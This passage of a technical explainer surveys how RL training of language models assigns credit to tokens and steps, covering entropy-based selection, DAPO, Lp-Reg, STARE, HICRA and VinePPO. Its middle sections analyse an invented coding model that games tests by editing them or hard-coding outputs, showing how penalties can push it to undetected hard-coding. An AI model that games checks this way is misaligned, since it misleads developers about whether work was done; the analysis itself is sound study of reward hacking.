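The base model was usually confident at positions that barely changed, as we would expect from the softmax gradient. The large changes fit the entropy account less well. SimpleRL made them mostly where the base model had been uncertain, but DAPO also made them where the base model had been confident.

The upper clipping limit appears to be part of the reason. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice, once with the usual upper limit of 0.28 and once with 0.2. With the higher limit, training changed more positions, and a larger share of the big changes were at positions where the base model had been confident. The higher limit lets an unlikely token's probability rise further, so the token has a better chance of becoming the most likely one.

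Even so, training rarely moved a token to the top rank if the base model had given it a very low probability. At high-divergence positions, the trained model's top-ranked token had been among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. About 5% of DAPO's top-ranked tokens at these positions had a base-model probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

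Training on only the 20% of tokens where the model is most uncertain would skip a position for as long as the model stayed confident there. Updates at other positions could still change the prediction, or its entropy could rise enough for the position to be included. But selecting tokens by entropy may miss some positions where DAPO changes the model.

### Which changes affect the answer?

Meng and colleagues tested whether the changed predictions matter by mixing the two models while generating a response. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, they drew the next token from the trained model instead. After a set number of these substitutions, the base model finished the response alone. In the reverse test, the trained model wrote the text and the base model supplied the tokens at high-divergence positions.

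The table shows roughly how many swaps per response, on average, it took to reach the other model's accuracy. It counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Test | Training method | Swaps per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AIME 2024** | | | | | |
| Trained model's tokens in base model's text | SimpleRL | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
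| | DAPO | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base model's tokens in trained model's text | SimpleRL | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| | DAPO | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| **AIME 2025** | | | | | |
| Trained model's tokens in base model's text | SimpleRL | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| | DAPO | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | over 33% |
| Base model's tokens in trained model's text | SimpleRL | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
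| | DAPO | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | under 4.5% |

The remaining small differences between the models probably contribute little to accuracy, even added up over thousands of tokens, because the base model matched the trained model without them. Accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps instead of depending on one decisive token, and for DAPO the gain took more than 200 swaps per response.

Most of the base model's substitutions looked reasonable, and many seemed interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. They still lowered accuracy, presumably because the model continued differently after them. The reverse test is harder to interpret, because inserting another model's tokens may itself lower accuracy. On AIME 2025, the SimpleRL model with base tokens scored below the base model, which suggests that mixing tokens from two models may account for part of the drop.

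These experiments concern a model that has already finished training, so they don't show which tokens it learned from. Meng and colleagues tried to use divergence during training by giving each token's advantage a weight of

w = 1 + 0.3 (σ(αD) − ½)

Here D estimates how much the model's recent updates changed its prediction at that token, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. A positive α gives fast-changing tokens up to 15% more weight, and a negative α gives them up to 15% less. Over three runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary DAPO averaged 42.5% on three sets of competition problems, compared with 45.1% for the version that favoured fast-changing tokens and 44.9% for the version that favoured slow-changing ones. Since opposite weightings gave nearly the same gain, the experiment doesn't show that fast-changing tokens should get more weight.

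### Should unlikely tokens count for more or less?

The entropy at a position is the same whichever token the model draws, so it can't distinguish a routine draw from a surprising one. Several methods use the probability of the sampled token instead, but they differ in how they treat unlikely tokens.

Yang and colleagues reduce the influence of unlikely tokens, because the large gradients from these tokens interfere with updates to likely ones. One of their methods, advantage reweighting, multiplies each token's advantage by απ + (1 − α), where π is the token's probability. With α at 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.1 keeps 55% of its advantage and one with a probability of 0.9 keeps 95%. Their other method, Lopti, updates the unlikely tokens first and the likely ones afterwards, so that the second update can correct side effects of the first. On logic puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter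 model, Lopti improved on GRPO by 38.5%, slightly more than reweighting did, and combining the two raised the improvement to 46.2%.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, worry about losing unlikely tokens. Words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" can start a new line of reasoning even when the model gives them a low probability. They call these words reasoning sparks, and found that GRPO gradually stopped the model from sampling them at low probabilities. Rewarding high entropy didn't solve the problem. It also encouraged irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine", and accuracy collapsed sooner than with plain GRPO.

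Their method, Lp-Reg, is meant to protect the useful words without encouraging the irrelevant ones. It removes every token whose probability is below 2% of the most likely token's and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, the cut-off is 0.018, so "wait" at 0.03 stays and "cost" at 0.001 is removed. When a wrong response contains a token that survives this filter but is among the least likely 1% or so in the batch, a KL term counteracts the penalty by keeping the model close to the rescaled distribution.

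With Lp-Reg, the Qwen3-14B base model averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66% better than earlier methods. Huang and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model for about 3,000 steps without a collapse. But the filter relies on useful words tending to be more probable than irrelevant ones, and it can't detect mistakes. If the faulty index in the median function had a probability of 3%, Lp-Reg could protect it as a reasoning spark.

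*Which Tokens Matter?* combines entropy and probability. A token's surprisal is −log π, and the entropy H is the average surprisal at that position. The relative surprisal index (RSI) compares the two:

RSI = 1 + (log π) / H

A token of average surprisal has an RSI of 0, a very predictable one is close to 1, and a surprising one is negative. The selection rule, RSI-S, keeps only tokens between −6 and an upper limit, which the researchers set to 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For a choice between two tokens, the limits used with the largest model have the following effect:

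| Probabilities | RSI of the likelier token | RSI of the other token | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | both |
| 80% and 20% | 0.55 | −2.2 | both |
| 95% and 5% | 0.74 | −14.1 | only the likelier |
| 99% and 1% | 0.82 | −81.2 | neither |

The researchers prove that 1/RSI equals the relative change in the gradient's size divided by the relative change in entropy when the sampled token's logit changes slightly. This connects the index to the gradient, but it doesn't show that tokens with moderate values are more useful. The rule also biases the average update in the 95-to-5 case, because it drops only the rare token.

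The table compares RSI-S with GRPO, with training on the top 20% of tokens by entropy, and with the method of Yang and colleagues. It shows average accuracy on problems from AIME 2024–2026 and from AMC 2022–2024, an easier American competition.

| Model | GRPO | Top 20% by entropy | Yang's method | RSI-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.15% | 11.64% | 11.83% | 14.25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.53% | 17.86% | 18.32% | 21.83% |
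| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.05% | 29.88% | 28.87% | 31.24% |

RSI-S did best at every size, but the result depends on the upper limit. For the largest model, the gain over GRPO was 2.19 points with a limit of 0.8, 0.08 with 0.9 and 1.06 with 0.95. The researchers suggest that larger models need fewer predictable tokens, but that doesn't explain why 0.95 did better than 0.9. Each setting was run with one random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

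### Using surprisal to control entropy

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, use unlikely tokens to stop entropy from collapsing. They derive how fast the entropy at a position changes when GRPO updates a token with probability p and advantage A:

dH/dη = −A Φ(p), where Φ(p) = p (ln p + H) − Σᵥ πᵥ² (ln πᵥ + H)

Here η is the size of the update. Φ is positive for tokens above a certain probability and negative for those below it, which gives four cases:

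| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Negative advantage | entropy rises | entropy falls |

For an 80-to-20 choice, Φ is 0.089 for the more likely token and −0.355 for the less likely one. An update to the less likely token has four times the effect, but the model draws that token only a quarter as often, so the two effects cancel on average if the choice doesn't affect the reward. Entropy falls when likely tokens also tend to be the better ones, such as the plan to sort first in the median example. A fall in entropy can therefore be a normal result of learning. But Luo and colleagues show that it can also reinforce itself, because a model with lower entropy draws fewer of the unlikely tokens that could reverse the fall.

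STARE ranks tokens by surprisal, separately for responses with positive and negative advantages. It gives the most surprising tokens a larger reward in the positive group and, in one version, a smaller penalty in the negative group, but only while average entropy is below a chosen target. Luo and colleagues report average accuracy 4% to 8% higher than with DAPO and other methods on AIME 2024 and 2025, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their experiments included agents that used tools over several turns.

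The methods based on probability agree more about penalties than about rewards:

| Method | Unlikely token in a correct response | Unlikely token in a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage reweighting | smaller reward | smaller penalty |
| Lp-Reg | no change | protection from the penalty, unless the token is too unlikely |
| RSI-S | no direct update if it is far more surprising than average | same rule |
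| STARE, while entropy is low | larger reward | smaller penalty |

All four weaken the penalties on at least some unlikely tokens, which makes sense because such penalties mostly make the most likely token even more likely. They disagree about whether rewards should be smaller or larger, which is harder to settle. Smaller rewards reduce interference with other tokens, while larger ones keep alternatives available. The better choice may depend on whether noisy updates or falling entropy is the greater problem in a particular training run.

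### Attention entropy

Uncertainty about the next token isn't the only kind of entropy researchers have used. As a language model processes a token, its attention layers assign weights to the earlier positions from which they take information. Li and colleagues, whose experiment with a random 20% of tokens had almost matched full training, measured how widely one layer spreads these weights:

H_att = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ / log N

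Here aⱼ is the weight on position j, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, and N is the number of visible positions. The value is 0 if all the weight is on one position and 1 if the layer spreads it evenly. Across about 98,000 tokens, attention entropy correlated only weakly (−0.19) with ordinary token entropy, so the two measures select different tokens.

Li and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B base model on the 20% of tokens in each response with the most concentrated attention, and separately on the 20% with the most diffuse attention. Training on the concentrated tokens was stable, but the average score on four benchmarks was 31.7%, against 34.4% for training on all tokens. With the diffuse tokens, five of eight runs collapsed and the average was 22.1%. The three surviving runs averaged 35.8% and scored 12.3% on AIME, compared with 5.8% for training on all tokens. Selecting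 only the successful runs exaggerates the benefit, and the researchers present them only as a sign that diffuse tokens can contain useful information.

Keeping all the tokens and changing their weights worked better. Emphasising concentrated tokens early in training and diffuse ones later raised the average to 37.2%, while the opposite order reached 36.9%. The difference was larger on AIME, where the first order scored 9.8% and the opposite order 3.8%. Changing the emphasis over time may therefore help, but the averages are so close that they are only weak evidence that attention entropy identifies which tokens the model should learn from first.

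### Does the 20% result hold up?

*Which Tokens Matter?* also retests Wang and colleagues' rule of training on the most uncertain 20% of tokens. The rule did slightly worse than GRPO on the two smaller models and 0.8 points better on the 7-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, since their gain was also small at 8 billion parameters. The new test also limited responses to 4,096 tokens, a fifth of their limit, which left less room for the longer reasoning that accompanied their gains.

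The high-entropy experiment by Li and colleagues, which matched full training on average but did worse on AIME, is consistent with this. The rule therefore seems to offer little benefit to small models, and these tests don't show whether the gains for larger ones are repeatable. The tests also used only Qwen models and mathematics. Wang and colleagues' evidence from outside that setting was weaker. The Mistral and science results from Meng and colleagues support the claim that training changes few predictions, which is different from the claim that a model can learn as well from 20% of its tokens.

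The evidence for sparse effects is strong because it includes direct interventions, in which replacing a small share of tokens moved accuracy most or all of the way from one model's level to the other's. But divergence from the trained model can't guide training from the start, because nobody can measure it until that model exists. Entropy can be measured at every step, and it is fairly good at identifying positions that will stay the same, since the model is confident at most of them. It is less reliable for finding positions that will change, because some uncertain predictions stay the same and DAPO changes some confident ones.

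## When a response is penalised, does the plan change or only the act?

A penalty can change both the plan and the act that followed it. On average, it has a larger effect on whichever of the two the model is less certain about. A model that sometimes produces one plan and sometimes another will therefore tend to drop the one that leads to penalties, while a model that almost always produces the same plan will tend to keep it and switch to an act that isn't penalised.

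### A plan with two possible acts

Suppose a coding model has to make a program pass a set of tests. It first writes a plan, which is a shortcut half the time and a proper solution the other half. After planning a shortcut, it edits the tests 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time it hard-codes the outputs, so the program just returns the answers the tests expect. A checker detects edited tests and gives those responses a reward of −1. All other responses get 0, including those with hard-coded outputs.

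This invented example treats each decision as one token with its own logit. As the softmax gradient showed, the average update at a choice between two options is then p(1 − p)d, where d is the difference in average reward. Shortcuts have an average reward of −0.8 and proper solutions 0, so the shortcut plan's logit gets

0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.20

The model chooses between the two acts only in the half of its responses that plan a shortcut. Editing the tests earns 1 less than hard-coding, so its logit gets

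0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (−1) = −0.08

The push on the plan is two and a half times as large as the push on the act, although the checker responds only to the act.

Now write p for the probability of the shortcut plan and q for the probability of editing the tests after it. The average updates are

- for the plan: −p(1 − p)q
- for the act: −pq(1 − q)

The plan's update is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times the act's, so it is larger whenever p is smaller than q. The table shows variations of the example.

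| Shortcut plan | Edits tests after a shortcut | Push on the plan | Push on editing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 50% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 5% | −0.013 | −0.024 |
| 99% | 80% | −0.008 | −0.16 |
| 50%, with a penalty for every shortcut | 80% | −0.25 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the plan stays at 50% while the model moves from editing the tests to hard-coding. The pressure on the plan falls in proportion to how often the model is penalised. At 5%, the pressure is a sixteenth of what it was at 80%, although the plan is no more honest.

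When the shortcut plan has a probability of 99%, it gets almost no push, and nearly all of the penalty's effect is on the act. If the checker instead penalises every shortcut, both acts get the same reward, so the full push of −0.25 goes to the plan and none to the acts.

We can follow these average updates in very small steps until only 1% of responses earn the penalty. The outcome depends heavily on how much probability the model gave its plan at the start.

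| Shortcut plan at the start | Shortcut plan at the end | Hard-coded responses at the start | Hard-coded responses at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 18% | 58% |
| 99% | 99% | 20% | 98% |

A developer who counted only edited tests would see the same success in all three cases. In the first, the model has mostly stopped taking shortcuts. In the last, it still plans a shortcut almost every time, but now hard-codes the outputs instead of editing the tests.

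The penalty can even strengthen the plan to take a shortcut if proper solutions sometimes fail. Suppose that passing the tests gives a reward of 1, the penalty cancels this reward if the response edits the tests, hard-coded outputs always pass, and proper solutions pass 70% of the time. If 80% of shortcuts edit the tests and the rest hard-code the outputs, shortcuts get an average reward of 0.2, and the push on a plan chosen 50% of the time is −0.125. Once fewer than 30% of shortcuts edit the tests, shortcuts get a higher average reward than proper solutions and the push becomes positive, reaching +0.06 at 5%.

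### Single responses can reinforce the wrong plan

These are averages over many responses, and a single response can have the opposite effect. In the original example, the average reward is −0.4. With that as the baseline, a response that edits the tests has an advantage of −0.6, and every other response has an advantage of +0.4.

| Response | How often | Advantage | Update to the shortcut plan | Update to editing the tests |
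|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, edits the tests | 40% | −0.6 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| Shortcut, hard-codes the outputs | 10% | +0.4 | +0.20 | −0.32 |
| Proper solution | 50% | +0.4 | −0.20 | none |
| Average | | | −0.20 | −0.08 |

A shortcut that escapes the penalty makes its plan more likely, because its reward of 0 is above the baseline. It also shifts the model from editing the tests to hard-coding more than any penalised response does. The plan becomes less likely on average only because the other two kinds of response have a larger combined effect.

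In GRPO, the signal also becomes rare. Once only 1% of responses are penalised, about 92% of groups of eight contain no penalised response, so they don't change the model, whatever plans they contain.

### Where the removed probability goes

A penalty makes a token less likely without specifying a replacement, and the logits of the alternatives rise in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that after planning a shortcut, the model has a third option of admitting that it can't solve the problem. Editing the tests has a probability of 80%, hard-coding 19% and admitting failure 1%. After one penalty for editing the tests, with an advantage of −1 and a learning rate of 1, the probabilities are 73.2%, 25.7% and 1.1%. Hard-coding gains 6.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 35%, while admitting failure gains 0.1 points, a relative increase of 13%.

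Whether this helps depends on which responses the model already gives high probability. In mathematics, the likely alternatives to a wrong step may well include the right one. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested this by training models on penalties alone. They sampled eight responses to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. One version updated the model only on correct responses, with a reward of +1, and another only on wrong ones, with a reward of −1. A third, Weighted-REINFORCE, used both but gave the positive rewards a tenth of the weight.

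The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one attempt per problem (Pass@1) and with 256 (Pass@256).

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
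| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on penalties alone nearly matched GRPO on a single attempt and kept the untrained model's range of solutions. The trained model's entropy on test problems stayed close to the untrained model's, while training on rewards alone made entropy drop quickly. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small given that one problem is worth 3.3 points, but the result for training on rewards alone is clear on the much larger MATH test.

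In a second model, Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off, penalties alone raised accuracy on MATH to 94.0%. That is about the same as GRPO's 93.9% and close to the 94.5% the model reaches with thinking on. Rewards alone did not improve accuracy. Penalties were enough to bring out an ability the model already had, so Zhu and colleagues describe them as refining what the model knows rather than introducing new behaviour.

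Their explanation is incomplete, however, because the two objectives are the same. The probabilities of a correct and a wrong response add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. With exact averages, training on rewards alone or penalties alone would therefore produce identical updates. The difference in results must come from how training approximates those averages.

Noise is one possible explanation. At a pass rate of 75%, training on rewards alone uses three-quarters of the responses and training on penalties alone uses a quarter, so rewards cause more random movement at choices that don't matter. Rewards also keep changing the model on problems it already solves every time, where there are no failures left to penalise.

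The formula in the paper's analysis could also explain why rewards made the model less varied and penalties didn't, if the training code used it as written. It uses the gradient of each token's probability instead of its log probability, which multiplies the update by the token's probability. Likely tokens then count for more than unlikely ones, so the updates at an irrelevant choice no longer cancel. At an 80-to-20 choice, rewards would raise the logit of the likelier option by 0.096 on average, and penalties would lower it by the same amount.

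### When a penalty also holds back correct answers

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* reports that penalties can also hold back correct responses, based on tests of one question at a time. Deng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question. If some were right and some wrong, they made a single GRPO update, recorded how the log-probability of the correct responses changed, and restored the original model before the next question. They tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

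After the update, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model became less likely to produce the correct responses to many AIME questions. In the other two models, the likelihood of the correct responses often rose only slightly. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalties and kept the rewards, the gains in likelihood were several times larger for many questions.

The questions with the smallest gains had wrong responses that were nearly right, or that gave the right answer in the wrong format. One problem asked how many numbers less than 30 are both prime and odd, and the answer is 9. A wrong response listed the primes correctly and planned to intersect them with the odd numbers, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8. The penalty also applied to the sound plan, including words such as "prime", "odd" and "intersection" that the correct response needed too.

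Removing all penalties lowered accuracy on new problems, even though it raised the probability of sampled correct answers more. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.1% on five benchmarks with GRPO and 39.8% without penalties. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that a model learns more from near misses than from random wrong answers. A near miss shares most of its text with a correct response, so comparing the two isolates the mistake, provided that the penalty on the shared text doesn't do too much damage.

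Deng and colleagues' method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), tries to limit that damage. It scores each token in a wrong response by how much penalising it would hold back the correct responses, then weakens the penalty on high-scoring tokens. In the single-update test, NTHR raised the probability of correct responses more than sparing the same number of random tokens did. In full training runs, it improved average accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO. The largest gain, for a 3-billion-parameter model, came entirely from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.5%, a difference of five answers on 40 problems.

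### Do the words of a plan affect the answer?

The plan in the shortcut example gets a large push because it greatly changes the expected reward. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much individual sentences matter in real reasoning. The study used ten MATH problems that DeepSeek's R1-Distill Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one wrong response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

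For each sentence, they had the model continue the response 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. In the first set, the model wrote a new sentence in its place, and they kept only the continuations where the new sentence differed in meaning from the original. They then compared the final answers in the two sets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A large divergence means the sentence changed which answers the model was likely to reach.

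Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked from an earlier approach, had more effect than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. About 16% of all sentences stated plans, 14% expressed doubt and 33% did calculations.

The ranking changed when Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model and forced it to answer at once, with calculations now mattering most. A calculation can reveal the answer even if an earlier plan had already determined that the model would perform it, so this method attributes some of the plan's effect to the calculation.

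In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. At first it counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which would give 20. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Expected accuracy rose sharply at that sentence, before the model had done the calculation. Forced answers did not show this rise.

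This is direct evidence that written plans can influence results, though the main experiment used only 20 responses. A sentence may seem unimportant because the model would have reached the same answer another way, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully account for this. The measure also differs from the update a plan gets in training, because it compares the plan with a different one, however rarely the model would write that alternative. A plan with a probability of 99% can therefore determine the answer and still get almost no update.

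### Does training change plans?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tracked planning text during training. To find it automatically, they collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. The kept phrases include "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". They counted tokens inside the kept phrases as planning tokens and all others as execution tokens. The results looked much the same after they removed 30% of the phrases at random.

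In several models, training first made execution tokens more predictable, as the models became reliable at calculation and formatting. The models then used more varied planning phrases, while their accuracy and response length rose. The steps that followed a given planning phrase stayed about as varied as before. Some stronger models skipped most of the first stage.

The researchers also had GPT-4o classify why responses failed during training. Failures caused by a faulty plan or strategy fell more than failures with other causes, such as calculation mistakes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the other failures didn't fall at all. So a single score for the whole response can improve planning without a separate score for the plan. But the training used both rewards and penalties, so the result doesn't show how much the penalties contributed. The result also relies on GPT-4o's judgement of why each response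 failed.

Planning tokens and forking tokens only partly overlap. More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

Wang, Xu and colleagues used these findings to design hierarchy-aware credit assignment (HICRA), which changes the advantage of each planning token to

A_new = A + 0.2 |A|

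This increases rewards by 20% and reduces penalties by 20%. In the failed median function, the correct plan would get −0.60 instead of −0.75. But HICRA identifies plans by their phrasing, whether they are good or bad, so it would treat a plan to take a shortcut the same way. In the shortcut example, the average push on that plan would change only from −0.20 to −0.19, because the larger rewards for proper solutions would offset most of the effect of the smaller penalties.

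| Model | Average gain of HICRA over GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base version | +4.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking switched off | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-trained version | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained version | +0.5 |

HICRA did better than GRPO on most benchmarks, but the gain for Llama was small and came with losses on two of the six. The result for Qwen2.5-7B needs checking, because HICRA's reported scores on four of the six benchmarks are identical to those of a competing method in the same table, which could be a copying error. The researchers also compared HICRA with an entropy bonus on all tokens, and that bonus didn't improve accuracy. Applying the same bonus to randomly chosen phrases would have better tested whether planning tokens are special.

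### Right answers reached by guessing

Rewards have the mirror-image problem. A response that guesses the right answer gets the same reward as one that works it out, and the reward also reinforces the decision to guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, separate the two sources of correct answers:

P(correct) = r + (1 − r) g

Here r is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning, and g is the probability of reaching it some other way. On a question with four options, g is about 0.25. If r is 0.2, the pass rate is 0.4 and half of the correct answers are guesses.

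GRPO gives a correct response a larger advantage when correct responses are rarer in its group. The only correct response in a group of 16 has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct response when eight are correct. A lucky guess on a hard question can therefore get a large advantage.

Over many samples, though, wrong guesses are penalised too. Suppose the model plans to guess half the time and to reason the other half, and guesses succeed 25% of the time. If reasoning succeeds 60% of the time, the average update to the plan to guess is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.60), or about −0.09. If reasoning succeeds only 10% of the time, the update is about +0.04. Rewards for lucky guesses are therefore noise as long as reasoning works better, but on questions the model can't yet solve by reasoning, guessing is the better way to earn the reward.

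Guessing matters less when there are many possible answers. Wang, Basu and colleagues found that 56% of the MATH training problems have answers from a limited set, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10. Always answering "2" would be right on 2.7% of problems. The ten most common answers cover 20.6%, so a model that picked one of the ten at random would be right about 2% of the time.

Their correction, SignBalance, gives every correct response the same advantage, c, and every wrong response −c times the ratio of correct to wrong responses. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 36.6% accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 36.3% for DAPO. It scored about six points higher than GRPO on each of two multiple-choice tests but three points lower on MATH-500. With a 3-billion-parameter model, its average was one point higher than GRPO's.

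Within a group, SignBalance gives correct guesses and correct reasoning equal credit, as GRPO does, because it multiplies all of the group's GRPO advantages by the same number. It differs from GRPO by giving less weight to questions that the model rarely gets right. This reduces the effect of lucky guesses on hard questions, but also the effect of rare successes that came from reasoning.

### Written plans and shared parameters

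The shortcut example assumes that the written plan determines what the model can do next. A real model might write "I will solve this properly" and edit the tests anyway. If it edited the tests in 40% of responses whichever plan it had written, both plans would have the same average reward, so the average push on the plan would be zero and the reward would change only the acts. The reward can change a written plan only to the extent that the plan affects what follows.

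*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning always affects its answer. The study varied whether prompts showed the final answer and found that performance depended far more on seeing the answer than on the reasoning text. This suggests that the reasoning may often justify an answer the model already has or expects. However, the study used mainly one dataset, and models aren't shown the answer in ordinary problem solving. In the *Thought Anchors* experiment, different sentences led to different answers, so the text does matter in at least some cases. Bogdan and colleagues nevertheless warn that written reasoning may not match the model's internal reasoning.

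The example also gives each choice its own logit, whereas a real model's choices share parameters. A penalty for editing the tests could therefore also make hard-coding less likely, if the model represents the two acts in a similar way. Penalties on other problems, where the model is less certain, could also affect the plan here, even at 99% probability. These side effects could also be harmful, as with the nearly correct answers that Deng and colleagues studied. The reward alone isn't enough to predict which questions will be affected, but they could partly predict this with a score based on how similarly the model represented the right and wrong responses. Of the ten questions with the smallest gains in probability, the score identified 50% in one model and 60% in another, compared with about 20% for a random ranking.

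### Is the model trying to avoid the penalty?

In the example, the update moves the model to hard-coding by making some acts less likely and others more likely. The model doesn't need to aim to avoid the penalty, or even to represent it.

AI researcher Alex Turner makes a general argument of this kind in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning won't normally produce one, because reward changes the computations that led to the reward and doesn't automatically become something the agent wants. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. By this definition, neither editing the tests nor hard-coding shows that a model is a reward optimiser. Both are unintended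 ways of completing the task, and training can reinforce them like any other behaviour.

The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems that search through possible actions and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO don't search in this way, but a language model trained with them could still learn to predict what a checker will penalise and plan accordingly. Turner has since accepted part of this point. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could reinforce reasoning about it.

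The two accounts predict different behaviour in the shortcut example. Suppose a developer tells the trained model, truthfully, that the checker now detects hard-coded outputs as well. A model that plans around predicted penalties should change its plan at once, while a model with only a reinforced habit should keep hard-coding until new penalties change the habit. An immediate change wouldn't prove that the model plans around penalties, though, because it might take the message as an instruction not to hard-code.

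## How can credit be given to single tokens or steps?

An algorithm can restart the model from points inside a response and measure how often it succeeds, train a second model to score the steps, divide the shared score unequally among the tokens, or compare each token with the output of a model that has more information. Each method is meant to reduce noise, because a shared score already gives every token its true advantage on average. Restarting preserves that average, but most of the methods that need less compute change it, so they help only if the reduction in noise outweighs the error they add.

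### Restarting from the middle of a response

PPO relies on a critic to predict the expected reward, but language models allow a more direct estimate. The state is only text, so software can give the model the prompt and the first part of a response and let it finish. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic with such restarts.

They split each sampled response into steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation. At the start of each step, the current model writes K continuations, η₁ to η_K, and their average reward is the estimated value of that state:

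V̂(s) = (1/K) Σₖ R(ηₖ)

A step a that takes the response from state s to state s′ then gets the advantage

Â(s, a) = r + γ V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

As in PPO, r is zero except at the end, and γ is 1. Every token in the step gets the step's advantage, and the rest of the algorithm is ordinary PPO. The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the model doesn't train on them.

The table applies this to the failed median function, using three steps. The results are invented, with four continuations from each point. In one of the four that start after the faulty code, the model corrects the index and passes.

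| Step | Passes when restarted before it | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Final reward minus value before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Code with the faulty index | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| Worked example and wrong answer | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0 (the reward) | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The three advantages add up to −0.75, which equals R − V̂ at the prompt, but the code now gets most of the blame and the plan gets some credit. Zhang instead gives VinePPO's advantage as the final reward minus V̂(s), shown in the last column. Under that formula, the sound plan still gets a negative advantage because of the later mistake. The two formulas have the same average, but the VinePPO paper's version is usually less noisy because it replaces the outcome of a single response with an average over several.

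Before PPO's clipping and rescaling, the estimated gradient is correct on average for any number of continuations K, even 1. The average result of continuations started after a step is an unbiased estimate of the step's true value. Continuations started before the step don't depend on which step the model chose, so their average acts as a baseline. A small K only adds noise. If the true pass rate after the plan were 85%, all four continuations would pass about half the time, so much of the plan's +0.25 could be luck. Kazemnejad and colleagues normally used nine continuations. On MATH, a model with 1.1 billion parameters reached 19.9% accuracy with K = 1, 21.2% with K = 3 and 23.0% with K = 9, compared with 18.1% for PPO.

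They compared the methods on two models, with the same number of training responses per question.

| Model and test | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
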